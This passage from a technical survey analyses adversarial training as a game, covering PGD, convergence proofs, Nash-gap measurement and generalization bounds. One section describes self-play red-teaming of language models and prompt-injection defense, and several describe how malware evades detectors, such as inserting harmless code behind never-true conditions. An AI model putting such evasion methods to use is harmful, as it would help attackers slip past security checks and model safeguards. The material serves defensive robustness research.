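For a linear classifier, a formula gives the attacker's best reply, but for a neural network, PGD only approximates it. The main evidence that PGD comes close is still an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, in which restarting PGD from 100,000 points led to similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. They also observed that the loss dips along the straight line between two of the attacks PGD found. The fixed-point argument for a pure equilibrium needs the attacker's near-best replies to form a convex set, and this dip means they don't.

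An exact solver can still find attacks that PGD misses. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example where each pixel of an MNIST image of an eight could change by at most 0.1. The strongest attack PGD found, after 200 steps from each of ten starting points, left the network predicting "eight", but the exact solver found an allowed change that made it predict "two". Similar losses from many restarts therefore don't prove that PGD has found a best reply, although one image can't establish how common such misses are.

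Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that projected gradient steps get close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of iterations. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, smooth activations, squared loss and untrained random weights. The required width grows as d^(5/2), where d is the number of input values. For MNIST, that means about 17 million hidden units times an unspecified constant. The attack must also be small, and the network's error must stay away from zero for every allowed attack. That last condition is reasonable before training, but training is meant to push the error towards zero.

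Deng and colleagues also show that the local maxima lie closer together when the inputs and attacks are scaled down, which may partly explain why restarts give similar losses. Neither result establishes that a local maximum is the worst attack.

### Convergence proofs for very wide networks

The strongest guarantees for the learner concern networks so wide that training hardly changes any individual weight. Close to its random starting point, such a network is almost linear in its weights, so the learner's problem is almost convex. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) combines this fact with a result from online learning. If a learner takes gradient steps on a sequence of convex losses, its average loss ends up close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, even when an opponent picks the losses. In adversarial training,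 the opponent picks them by choosing the attacked inputs.

Let L_A(θ) be the average loss on training data attacked by some method A, such as PGD, and let φ(θ) now be the average loss under the worst attacks. For deep ReLU networks, their theorem says that at some step t of the training run

L_A(θ_t) ≤ min over θ near the start of φ(θ) + ε.

The theorem allows any attack method A, including one whose output jumps when the weights change. This generality limits its guarantee, because if A left every input unchanged, the theorem would show only that ordinary training works. In addition, the bound applies to the best network seen during training, which may not be the last one.

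The required width is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, where H is the number of layers and R limits how far the weights may move from their starting values. With R = 1, two layers and ε = 0.1, this is about 650 billion units per layer, multiplied by an unspecified constant. After each step, the algorithm projects the weights back into the allowed region around their starting values, which nobody does in practice. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, the proof does not need the projection.

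A network that comes close to the best one nearby is useful only if the best one is robust. Gao and colleagues assume that a robust classifier exists in the function space associated with infinitely wide networks, and prove that a wide enough finite network can approximate it. The required width grows exponentially with the number of input values in the case where they calculate it.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed this exponential growth for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and they don't need the projection. They assume that the training examples are well separated. Inputs are scaled to length 1, any two of them are at least s apart, and the attacker can move each by a distance of at most r. The width is then polynomial in d and in

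(n/ε)^(1/γ), with γ = s(s − 2r),

where n is the number of training examples. If s = 1.2 and r = 0.05, the exponent 1/γ is about 0.76. If just two examples are only 0.3 apart, it rises to about 17, and for 50,000 examples and ε = 0.1 the expression is around 10⁹⁵. The condition applies even to pairs with the same label, so near-duplicate photographs are a problem. Zhang and colleagues checked 500 images from CIFAR-10 and found that very few had close neighbours, and they suggest leaving such images out and accepting errors on them.

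Under these conditions adversarial training reaches a loss of at most ε on the attacked training data. If the attacks are also the worst possible, the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The attacker can't raise the loss above ε, and the learner can't lower it below zero, so the Nash gap is at most ε. This argument requires a robust loss near zero, so it doesn't apply to networks that still make many errors on attacked training data. If training uses PGD instead of the exact worst attack, the robust loss may be larger than ε.

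Training without attacks isn't a practical way to get the same result. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies a setting in which ordinary gradient descent eventually reaches a robust solution. However, the distance to the best margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance reached after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes very wide networks and finds that ordinary training can make the error under attack grow without limit if it runs until the network fits the data perfectly, while stopping early avoids this.

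### Measuring the Nash gap

The theorems don't cover networks of practical size, so it makes sense to measure how far a trained network is from equilibrium. One can bound each player's share of the Nash gap separately.

| Player | Lower bound on the gain | Upper bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Freeze the network, run stronger fresh attacks and record how much the loss rises | Use a verifier to bound the worst loss, and subtract the current loss |
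| Learner | Freeze the attacked data, train a network on them and record how much the loss falls | Take the current loss, since cross-entropy can't go below zero |

"Fresh" means the attacker starts again against the finished network, with more steps, more restarts or a different method. In the experiments of Robey and colleagues, for example, switching from 40-step PGD to APGD gained the attacker 1.5 points against the best PGD-trained checkpoint. The true gain may be larger, because a better attack may exist.

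A test of the learner should both continue training the existing network on the frozen attacks and train new networks from scratch, since either may find a better reply. Farnia and Ozdaglar continued training the existing network when they tested GANs. An adversarially trained classifier would probably do badly on this test, because a large network can memorize a fixed set of images, attacked or not. The measured gain could then be nearly as large as the current loss, even if the original classifier were the best possible commitment.

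A fairer test gives the attacker a mixed strategy. The experimenter saves attacks on the same training examples from many points in the run, then trains a new network on all of them together. If the new network does hardly better on these attacks than the final network does under its own worst attacks, then the final network and a random draw from the saved attacks are close to a mixed equilibrium. In the one-feature example, the learner can improve against a single full push but not against the three-to-one mixture of pushes.

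*Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026), which trains two networks against each other for a different purpose, proposes monitoring both gains and proves that the current loss differs from the value of the game by at most the larger gain. The bound requires the true gains, and a failed search gives only lower bounds on them. Measurements of both gains for adversarially trained classifiers are hard to find. Robustness tests usually measure only how well attacks work, which is enough for a learner who has already committed to a network but doesn't establish a Nash equilibrium.

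### Self-play training of language models

Researchers also use Nash equilibrium to justify some recent safety training for language models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model alternates between writing harmful prompts and answering them safely. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the model, in its role as defender, answers every prompt safely. The defender could guarantee itself a reward of at least zero by refusing everything, so a defender that reliably gives some prompt an unsafe answer worth −1 can't be in equilibrium. The theorem assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, and the appendix states that it is "not a guarantee of convergence to one". *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender in a sequential game, adds that the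 theorem guarantees safety only on average over the defender's random answers.

The reported results are some way from that equilibrium. Two automated single-turn attacks succeeded between 17.0% and 55.5% of the time on three models before training, and between 10.5% and 45.2% after. The tests used a different judge from the one that gave the rewards in training, so the figures don't exactly measure the gap in the training game, but an attacker evidently still had a lot to gain. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) describes an older method with a stated guarantee of approximate convergence. It mixes a population of attackers and defenders and uses fictitious play, instead of relying on the latest version of each.

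OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale to defend against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against many defenders at once, because attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a smaller controlled experiment, they played saved attackers against saved defenders and found that later attackers were almost always better at breaking every defender, including earlier defenders. This is evidence of progress rather than cycling, but it doesn't show that the players were close to an equilibrium. In one exercise, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, which is a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve.

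## Attackers who choose among discrete edits

Malware authors change programs in discrete steps. They can add or leave out an import, a string or a whole section of code, and the program must still run afterwards. Detectors that examine files without running them often use binary features, each equal to 1 if the file contains a particular item and 0 if it doesn't. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), an attacker can alter almost any such feature by padding the file with useless sections or system calls.

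*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes Windows programs with 22,761 binary features, one for each operating-system function that appeared in its collection. The attacker may change a 0 to a 1 but not the reverse, since removing a function call could break the malware. A program that calls 100 of these functions therefore has 2^22,661 possible edited versions. Because this set is finite, Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium if the learner also has finitely many models. The guarantee holds even though the set isn't convex (the midpoint between two different versions isn't the feature vector of any program).

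### A detector with two indicators

Suppose a piece of malware has two indicators, a string and an import. The detector has time to inspect only one, and the attacker has time to hide only one, for example by encrypting the string. The learner's loss is 1 if the malware gets through and 0 if the detector catches it.

| | Attacker hides the string | Attacker hides the import |
|---|---|---|
| Detector inspects the string | 1 | 0 |
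| Detector inspects the import | 0 | 1 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the attacker does best by hiding the indicator the detector inspects, and the detector does best by inspecting the one left visible. If the detector inspects the string with probability p, hiding the string succeeds with probability p and hiding the import succeeds with probability 1 − p. The detector minimizes the larger of these probabilities by choosing p = ½. By the same reasoning, the attacker hides each indicator half the time, and the malware gets through half the time.

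A detector that flagged every file showing either indicator would never miss this malware, so the learner randomizes only because inspections are limited. Real security teams face such limits. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* separates learning what attackers prefer from deciding what to inspect, and allows the inspection decision to be random.

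*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that Vorobeychik and Li found the defender's best policy tends to be either to randomize uniformly or not to randomize at all. The even split in this game depends on the game's symmetry. If a visible import reveals the malware only 80% of the time, the learner should inspect the import about 56% of the time, more often than the reliable string. The attacker then hides the string more often, and the loss rises to 0.56.

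### What a half-hidden indicator means

Gradient methods need features that can vary continuously, so researchers often let each feature take any value between 0 and 1. Let a and b be the visibility of the string and the import, and let w be the probability that the detector inspects the string. The chance of catching the malware is

w · a + (1 − w) · b.

If the attacker hides the string with probability q and the import otherwise, the string's average visibility is a = 1 − q and the import's is b = q. Putting these averages into the formula gives the correct chance of detection, so a half-hidden string can stand for a string that the attacker hides half the time. The continuous game has a pure equilibrium at w = a = b = ½, which reproduces the mixed equilibrium of the original game.

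This works because the formula is a weighted sum. A score that contains the product ab is still linear in each feature separately, but the averages give the right answer only if the attacker hides the two indicators independently. Here the attacker always hides exactly one, so ab is 0 in every edited file, but the averages a = b = ½ give ab = ¼.

For a neural network the interpretation can fail completely. Suppose a network examines both indicators, computes the score

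max(0, 2a − 1) + max(0, 2b − 1),

and blocks the file if the score is at least ½.

| Version of the file | a | b | Linear score a + b | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| String hidden | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Import hidden | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both half-hidden | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |

The network and the linear rule both block every version the attacker can produce, and they give each version the same score. They differ only on the half-hidden file, which doesn't exist. An attack on the continuous features would nevertheless make the network look vulnerable, but not the linear rule.

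### Optimality under k edits

Local equilibria for continuous actions compare an attack only with others within a small radius. Distinct binary feature vectors are at least 1 apart, so an attack has no neighbours within any smaller radius and is trivially a local maximum. Local minimax points have the same problem, because the distance the attacker may move shrinks with the change in the weights, and once that distance is below 1 the attacker can't move. Under either definition, any edited dataset forms a local equilibrium with a network trained on it to a local minimum.

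A more useful definition counts edits. Let H(x, x′) be the number of features in which x and x′ differ. An attack x\* is k-edit optimal against the weights θ if

f(θ, x′) ≤ f(θ, x\*) for every allowed x′ with H(x′, x\*) ≤ k.

When the learner moves first, the corresponding condition is that θ\* locally minimizes the highest loss the attacker can reach within k edits of x\*. If k equals the number of features, x\* must be a best reply among all allowed attacks. When one edit changes several features together, as adding a piece of code usually does, counting edits makes more sense than counting features.

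The choice of k matters even with two indicators. Suppose the detector inspects the import while the attacker hides the string, so the detector catches the malware. No single edit helps the attacker, because revealing the string doesn't prevent detection and the attacker can't hide both indicators. The pair is therefore an equilibrium for k = 1. With two edits, the attacker can reveal the string and hide the import, which gets the malware through, so the pair isn't an equilibrium for k = 2.

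When the score is linear and the total number of edits is limited, k = 2 is enough to guarantee the best reply, because swapping one edit for another can always improve a choice that isn't the best. This guarantee doesn't hold for networks, and checking larger values of k quickly becomes impractical. With 10,000 features, an attack has 10,000 neighbours one edit away, about 50 million two edits away and about 167 billion three away.

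### Finding the best edit

Against a linear detector, an attacker whose edits all have the same cost makes the edits that lower the score most. If the costs differ, finding the minimum-cost set of edits that brings the score below the threshold is a version of the knapsack problem. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, note that finding the minimum-cost evasion of a linear classifier with binary features is NP-hard. An algorithm by Lowd and Meek finds an evasion whose cost is at most twice the minimum.

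For other classifiers, Li and Vorobeychik use a greedy search. It picks a feature at random, changes it if that improves the attacker's objective, and repeats. The search can stop at an attack that is only 1-edit optimal, so they run it from several random starting points. In their tests, the chance of missing the best attack fell quickly as they added starting points, though they acknowledge that the number needed can be exponential in general.

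Greedy search fails when two edits help only in combination. Let a and b now indicate whether the attacker has added two harmless-looking items, and suppose a network with two ReLU units blocks the file when the score

1 + max(0, a + b) − 4 · max(0, a + b − 1)

is positive. The unedited file scores 1. Adding either item alone raises the score to 2, but adding both lowers it to −1, and the file gets through. A greedy search from the original file stops immediately. A gradient search does too, because the score rises at first in every direction the attacker can move.

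Exact methods can prove that no smaller attack exists, which greedy search can't. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) finds the smallest change that fools a collection of decision trees by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) searches a graph of possible versions of the input. Both methods still take exponential time in the worst case.

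### Building the game from a growing list

The full table of models and attacks is too large to write down, but its equilibrium may involve only a few of them. The double oracle method starts with a short list of actions for each player and finds a mixed equilibrium of that small game. It then computes each player's best reply from the full set, adds any new replies to the lists and repeats. When neither player has a better reply outside the lists, the current mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game.

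In the game with two indicators, suppose the learner's list starts with "inspect the string" and the attacker's starts with "hide the string". The learner adds "inspect the import", and the attacker replies by adding "hide the import". The next mixture gives each action probability one half, and the method stops. If there are finitely many actions and the best replies are exact, the method always stops at an equilibrium.

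Li and Vorobeychik's exact method expands only the attacker's list of attacks. It chooses a linear classifier by solving a mixed-integer program against the attacks found so far, computes each attacker's reply, adds the new attacks and solves again. This gives a Stackelberg solution for attackers who have their own costs and leave a message unchanged if evading the filter would cost too much. A separate attacker for every malicious message would make the program too large, so Li and Vorobeychik group the messages into 100 clusters.

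They also propose a simpler method, RAD, which works with any classifier. RAD trains on the original data, then repeatedly adds an attack on each malicious example and retrains on everything collected so far. It stops when every new attack is already in the training data. This must eventually happen if the feature space is finite, and it took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments. The final training loss is then an upper bound on the loss under the attackers' replies to the final classifier, because the training data includes those replies.

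RAD can stop without reaching a Nash equilibrium. For example, if there are two indicators and the detector must always inspect the same one, RAD stops once both attacks are on the list, but the attacker can still evade the detector every time. The upper bound also applies only to the attacks that the search finds, so the true loss can be higher if the search misses a best reply.

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) tested RAD on emails represented by 2,000 binary word features. Retraining made all four types of classifier substantially more robust, but a three-layer neural network remained less robust than naive Bayes, logistic regression and a support vector machine. The ranking differed on images with continuous features.

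### Relaxing the features and rounding back

Brückner and colleagues expected that enlarging a discrete action set would tend to make the learner too defensive. In a zero-sum game, this is because the enlarged set contains every real version of the file, so the worst loss over it is at least as high as the worst real loss. A learner who trained the network on the half-hidden file would be fixing a weakness that no attacker could exploit. Brückner and colleagues offer no proof for games that are not zero-sum.

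Most methods round the continuous attack back to 0s and 1s, which can cause the opposite error. Rounding the half-hidden file gives either a version that the network catches or one with both indicators hidden, which the attacker can't produce. When the rounded attack is weaker than the best edit the attacker can make, the learner underestimates the attacker.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues generate attacks by relaxing and rounding as follows:

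1. Start from the original features and take 50 gradient steps of size 0.02 that raise the loss, keeping every feature between 0 and 1.
2. Set each feature to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and to 0 otherwise, then restore any feature that the original program had.
3. Keep the result only if its loss is higher than the original program's.

"Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware" compares four attacks on binary features. Two take gradient steps on continuous values and then round the results to bits. Deterministic rounding uses the same threshold for every feature, while randomized rounding draws a new one for each. The other two attacks flip bits directly, either many at each step or only the one with the largest partial derivative of the loss. For the weight updates, the paper cites Danskin's theorem, which covers finite attack sets but doesn't guarantee that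 an update will reduce the worst-case loss when several attacks tie for the highest loss.

The table shows the percentage of malware that evaded each trained network. The last column shows the results for an attack by Grosse and colleagues that raises the network's "harmless" output. None of these networks had trained against this attack.

| Training attack | No attack | Deterministic rounding | Randomized rounding | Many flips per step | One flip per step | Grosse and colleagues |
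|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Deterministic rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Randomized rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Many flips per step | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One flip per step | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

Each network resists the attack it trained on, but this is a poor predictor of how well it resists the others. The network trained on single flips is the extreme case, missing 7.9% of malware under its own attack and 99.5% under either rounding attack. This is probably partly because the attacks differ in size. Fifty single flips change at most 50 features, whereas 50 gradient steps of 0.02 can push thousands of features from 0 to 1, so that network effectively trained for a game with a smaller edit budget.

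In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) measured how much the rounding rule matters. With full knowledge of each model, they attacked Android malware detectors that use 10,000 binary features. Their rounding method sorts the features by how far the continuous attack moved them, then flips them one at a time until the detector classifies the app as benign. They also designed σ-binary, an attack whose objective includes a smooth approximation of the number of changed features. The table gives the percentage of 3,104 malicious apps that evaded detection, with no limit on the number of changes.

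| Detector | Carlini–Wagner attack, best older rounding | Same attack, new rounding | σ-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training with randomized rounding | 26.1 | 68.4 | 99.5 |
| Adversarial training with a mixture of attacks | 37.2 | 65.4 | 96.6 |
| PAD-SMA | 8.3 | 36.8 | 94.6 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the squared length of the change, which tends to produce many small fractional changes that simple rounding erases. The ordinary network seemed to stop about half of the attacks only because of the older rounding. PAD-SMA, which combines adversarial training with a second network that flags suspicious inputs, had let through less than 17% of malware in an earlier evaluation with 15 attacks. Under the σ-binary attack, it let through 36% when the attacker changed fewer than 10 features and 90% with up to 50 changes. Adversarial training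 forces attackers to make more edits, but those who can make many still usually evade detection.

### Changes to features and changes to files

All of these attacks change lists of features rather than the programs themselves. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) list four conditions for an attack on a real file. The attacker must be able to make the edit automatically, the program must still work, the result must look plausible to a human analyst, and the edit must survive preprocessing such as the removal of unused code.

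Meeting these conditions usually changes features the attacker didn't intend to change. To add one function call, for instance, the attacker may also have to add its parameters and the libraries it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. They may raise or lower the detector's score, and the attacker generally can't calculate their exact effect in advance.

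The paper proves two theorems about when a real attack exists. First, if the allowed changes to the feature vector include everything that real edits can do, and none of them fools the detector, then no real edit to a file fools it either. Second, if some allowed change fools the detector, and the attacker can produce every allowed feature vector in a working program, then a real attack exists.

A limit on the number of changed features often breaks that condition. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear detector for Android malware, and Sec-SVM, a version that spreads its weights so an attacker has to change more features. They cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps, recorded all the features each piece added, and inserted the most useful pieces into malware behind conditions that are never true. They limited new permissions but not the total number of features.

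The attack evaded both detectors with every app that the editing software could process without crashing. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but this hardly affected the size and other statistics of the edited apps. Counting added features therefore overestimated the protection Sec-SVM provides.

*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that tests the two kinds of attack separately. Detectors must first keep false alarms on harmless apps to 1% or less. One track then measures how much malware they catch after 25, 50 and 100 changes to the feature vector, and the other uses real apps that have been edited. Even in the second track, the attacker can change at most 100 features, whereas Pierazzi and colleagues' attacker had no such limit.

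### How far attacks fall short of the best edit

A fair comparison of search methods must give each method the same list of edits. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for Android malware. The edits are thousands of code fragments from harmless apps, and each fragment's effect on the features is known in advance. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that decides which fragment to add next and when to test the file against the detector. The main alternative is a greedy attack that ranks fragments by how much each one lowers the score.

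In the setting most favourable to them, the attackers practised on a substitute detector of the same type as the target but trained on different data. They could then submit each file to the target up to 20 times, seeing only its verdict. The test files were malware from the following year that all seven types of detector had caught before the attack. The table gives the percentage of these files that evaded detection, averaged over three feature sets and ten repetitions, for four of the detectors and for all seven together.

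| Target detector | Learned search | Greedy search | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 99.1 | 99.1 | 74.2 |
| Random forest | 93.3 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | 96.5 | 94.5 | 57.9 |
| DRMD, trained by reinforcement learning | 90.2 | 25.2 | 16.8 |
| Average of all seven | 96.6 | 77.7 | 62.6 |

Greedy search does as well as learned search against the linear detector, where the effects of separate edits add up, but it does worse than choosing edits at random against the random forest. A tester who relied on the greedy attack would conclude that 22% of the malware couldn't evade detection, when the true figure is at most 3.4%. Some of the gap may come from differences between the substitute and the target, which affect the greedy attack more because it relies on the substitute's scores.

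Training against greedy search, a weak attack, produces weaker detectors. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacker with full access to the current detector, added every successful evasion to the detector's training data and retrained it. Hardening against the learned attack reduced the success rates of both the learned and greedy attacks to below 17%. Detectors hardened against the greedy attack were more than five times as vulnerable to the learned one.

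The hardened detectors lost some of their robustness when the attacker could make edits that weren't available in training. An equilibrium of an edit game therefore holds only for a particular list of edits, and malware authors keep finding new edits. Updating a hardened detector on newer apps restored its accuracy but reduced its robustness, unless each update included newly generated attacks.

Attacks on feature vectors sometimes predict real attacks well. *Tarallo* (2024) attacked two neural networks that classify programs by what they do when run, and succeeded up to 99% of the time both on the feature sequences and on real programs. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) made a detector of malicious PDF files 100% robust to EvadeML, an attack that edits real files, by reducing the detector's features to 0s and 1s. Retraining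 the detector on feature-level attacks preserved this robustness but slightly worsened its performance at very low false-alarm rates. The test used only one search method, so a stronger one might still have found evasions.

Text classifiers face a similar problem, because an attacker can replace a word but can't move it slightly. Many training methods instead perturb the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each word. Raina and colleagues note that researchers have blamed these methods' limited success on perturbations that don't resemble real edits. On film reviews, PGD training on embeddings raised accuracy under a character-altering attack from 20.1% to 26.1%, while training on reviews edited by that attack raised it to 37.4%. Under a synonym attack that neither method had trained on, accuracy was about the same, at 26.7% with PGD training and 26.1% with training on edited reviews.

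### Detectors that added features can't fool

If attackers can only add features, the learner can remove their advantage by using a monotonic detector, whose score never falls when a feature is added. Leaving the file unchanged is then a best reply to every such detector. The unedited files and the best monotonic detector for the original data therefore form a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, which does not require convexity, randomization or adversarial training. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* uses monotonicity to prove that a detector is robust.

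The guarantee comes with a loss of accuracy, because the detector can't treat any feature as evidence that a file is harmless. Pierazzi and colleagues cite earlier work on Windows malware in which monotonic detectors had high false-alarm rates and detected 13% less malware on average. The guarantee also disappears if the attacker can remove or disguise a feature, as in the game with two indicators. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might evade a monotonic detector by starting from a harmless app and adding as little malicious code as possible.

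## Whether an equilibrium on the training sample holds for the data distribution

In adversarial training, the learner and attacker play a game on n training examples, but the learner will use the network on new ones. In this sample game, the learner minimizes φ_n(θ), the average robust loss over the n examples. In the population game, it minimizes φ_P(θ), the expected robust loss on a new example from the data distribution P. An exact equilibrium of the sample game can be useless in the population game.

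Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a very flexible filter has memorized its training sample. It blocks every version of the sample's spam emails that the attacker is allowed to produce, and lets everything else through. If the attacker can't turn a legitimate training email into one of those blocked versions, the filter makes no errors on the sample, even under attack. The attacker can't raise the error and the learner can't lower it, so this filter and any attack form a Nash equilibrium. On new mail, the filter misses nearly all the spam, so its error is about 50%.

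### Lists of changes and rules for changing

The learner's robust loss, the Nash gap and the players' actions might each carry over from the sample to the population. The robust loss is defined on new data because the network produces an output for any input. But the attacker's action in the sample game is a list δ₁, …, δₙ with one change per training example. A new email has no entry in that list, so we can't check whether the list is still a best reply or compute the Nash gap on new data.

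In the population game, the attacker needs a rule that gives a change for every possible example. "Run 40 steps of PGD against the current network" is such a rule. Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, treat the rule as an infinitely long list with an entry for each possible example. As on the sample, the maximum of the average then equals the average of the maxima:

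max over rules of E[loss] = E[max over δ of loss] = φ_P(θ).

When the attack is a rule, an equilibrium can carry over approximately. In the one-feature game where alternating replies made the weight change sign forever, suppose the feature is now noisy, with an average of 0.01 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 0.01. The equilibrium attack on a sample moves every example back by the sample average. With 10,000 examples, that average typically differs from the true one by about 0.0001, so on new data the attacked feature remains slightly informative about the label. The learner's best reply is then a weight of about 0.01 instead of 0, but switching to it would lower the learner's cost by only about 0.0000005.

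The strongly convex penalty keeps the two equilibria so close. A network's loss is not strongly convex, so a slight change in the data can move the best weights a long way. The available theorems about networks therefore concern the robust loss, not the weights.

These theorems also assume that new examples, before the attacker changes them, come from the same distribution as the training examples. The theorems therefore don't cover ordinary drift in mail or apps.

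### Bounds that hold for every network at once

The most direct guarantee bounds the difference between φ_n and φ_P for all available networks together. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, apply a standard bound of this kind to the robust loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − η every θ satisfies

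φ_P(θ) ≤ φ_n(θ) + 2ℜ + 3√(log(2/η) / (2n)).

ℜ is the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses. To compute it, one assigns a random sign, +1 or −1, to each training example, multiplies each example's robust loss by its sign, and finds the network with the largest average product. ℜ is the expected value of this largest average over the random signs. If the networks could produce any pattern of losses between 0 and 1, ℜ would be ½ and the bound would be useless. The last term is small in comparison, about 0.018 for 50,000 examples and η = 0.05.

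If φ_n and φ_P differ by at most κ for every network, then the learner's best commitment on the sample has a φ_P within 2κ of the best possible. A Stackelberg equilibrium of the sample game is therefore an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium of the population game, regardless of how training found it.

Yin and colleagues calculated how much the attack adds to the complexity of linear classifiers. An attacker who can move each of d features by up to ε can lower the correct label's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the learner limits the Euclidean length of the weight vector w to W, that sum can be as large as W√d, and the attack adds up to εW√(d/n), where n is the number of training examples. If the learner limits the sum itself to W, the attack adds at most εW/√n. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, the first bound is about 55 times the second,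 although limiting the sum to W is also a much stricter constraint.

For ReLU networks whose layers can together stretch an input by a factor of at most r, they proved that the complexity is at least of order

r · (‖X‖/n + ε√(d/n)),

where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values in the sample. Without an attack, earlier bounds for networks with limited weights grow only logarithmically with d. The new result shows that some available networks can fit the sample much better than the population, but not that training would choose them. In experiments on MNIST, penalizing the sum of absolute weights reduced the gap between training and test data.

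*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that classical theory guarantees generalization for the aggregated objective, but not for the robustness requirements within it. For instance, if a learner minimizes the sum of the clean and robust losses, the clean loss might improve on new data while the robust loss worsens by the same amount. The thesis therefore treats robustness as a constraint and develops guarantees for the constrained problem.

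### When the best filter on the sample is the wrong choice

The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. If it is finite and there is no attacker, a learner with enough data can safely pick any classifier from the set that does best on the sample. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this can fail under attack, even when the set has a VC dimension of 1 and contains a classifier with zero robust error.

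A small version of their construction shows how. It has 300 spam emails, and no two share an allowed version. Every filter in the set blocks all 300 originals, but for 100 of them it lets through exactly one edited version each. Different filters let through different edited versions, and for every choice of 100 emails, the set contains a filter that fails on edited versions of those 100. New mail consists of 200 of the 300 emails in equal proportions, and one filter blocks every allowed version of those 200.

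Of 300 possible emails, only 200 ever arrive, and the learner sees 100 of those. It picks a filter with no weak spots on the 100 it sees, so the robust error on the sample is zero. That filter must have 100 weak spots among the other 200 emails, only half of which ever arrive. The learner can't tell which half, so on average 50 of the weak spots are on emails that arrive, and the robust error on the data distribution is 50/200, or 25%.

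A majority vote of any three filters from the set has no weak spots at all, because no two of them fail on the same version. The vote isn't itself in the set, so a learner restricted to the set can't use it. Montasser and colleagues proved that some learner with this extra freedom always succeeds if the VC dimension V is finite. When a perfect robust classifier exists in the set, the number of examples it needs to reach a robust error of κ with probability 1 − η is at most of order

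(V · V\*/κ) · log(V · V\*/κ) + (1/κ) · log(1/η).

V\* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. It can be exponential in V, but for linear classifiers V and V\* are of the same order. With V = V\* = 100 and κ = 0.1, the first term is about 1.2 million before multiplying by an unspecified constant. If no perfect classifier exists, the bound depends on 1/κ² instead of 1/κ.

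The bound doesn't depend on how many changes the attacker can make. But the learner must repeatedly find a classifier with no robust errors on a small subset of the data, then combine these classifiers by boosting, which builds a strong classifier from weak ones. Nobody can carry out this procedure exactly for large networks. The VC dimension also usually grows with the number of parameters, so the bound is uninformative for a network with millions of weights trained on 50,000 images.

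### Training that barely depends on any one example

A different approach analyses the training algorithm. Suppose that replacing one training example moves the final weights by at most s on average, and that the loss changes by at most G per unit of movement in the weights. The robust loss then changes at most that fast too, and Ozdaglar and colleagues show that

E[φ_P(θ) − φ_n(θ)] ≤ G · s

for the trained weights θ. The bound doesn't mention the size of the network, but the number of training steps enters through s. For gradient descent-ascent with step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, their bound on s falls as 1/n but grows as a power of the number of steps.

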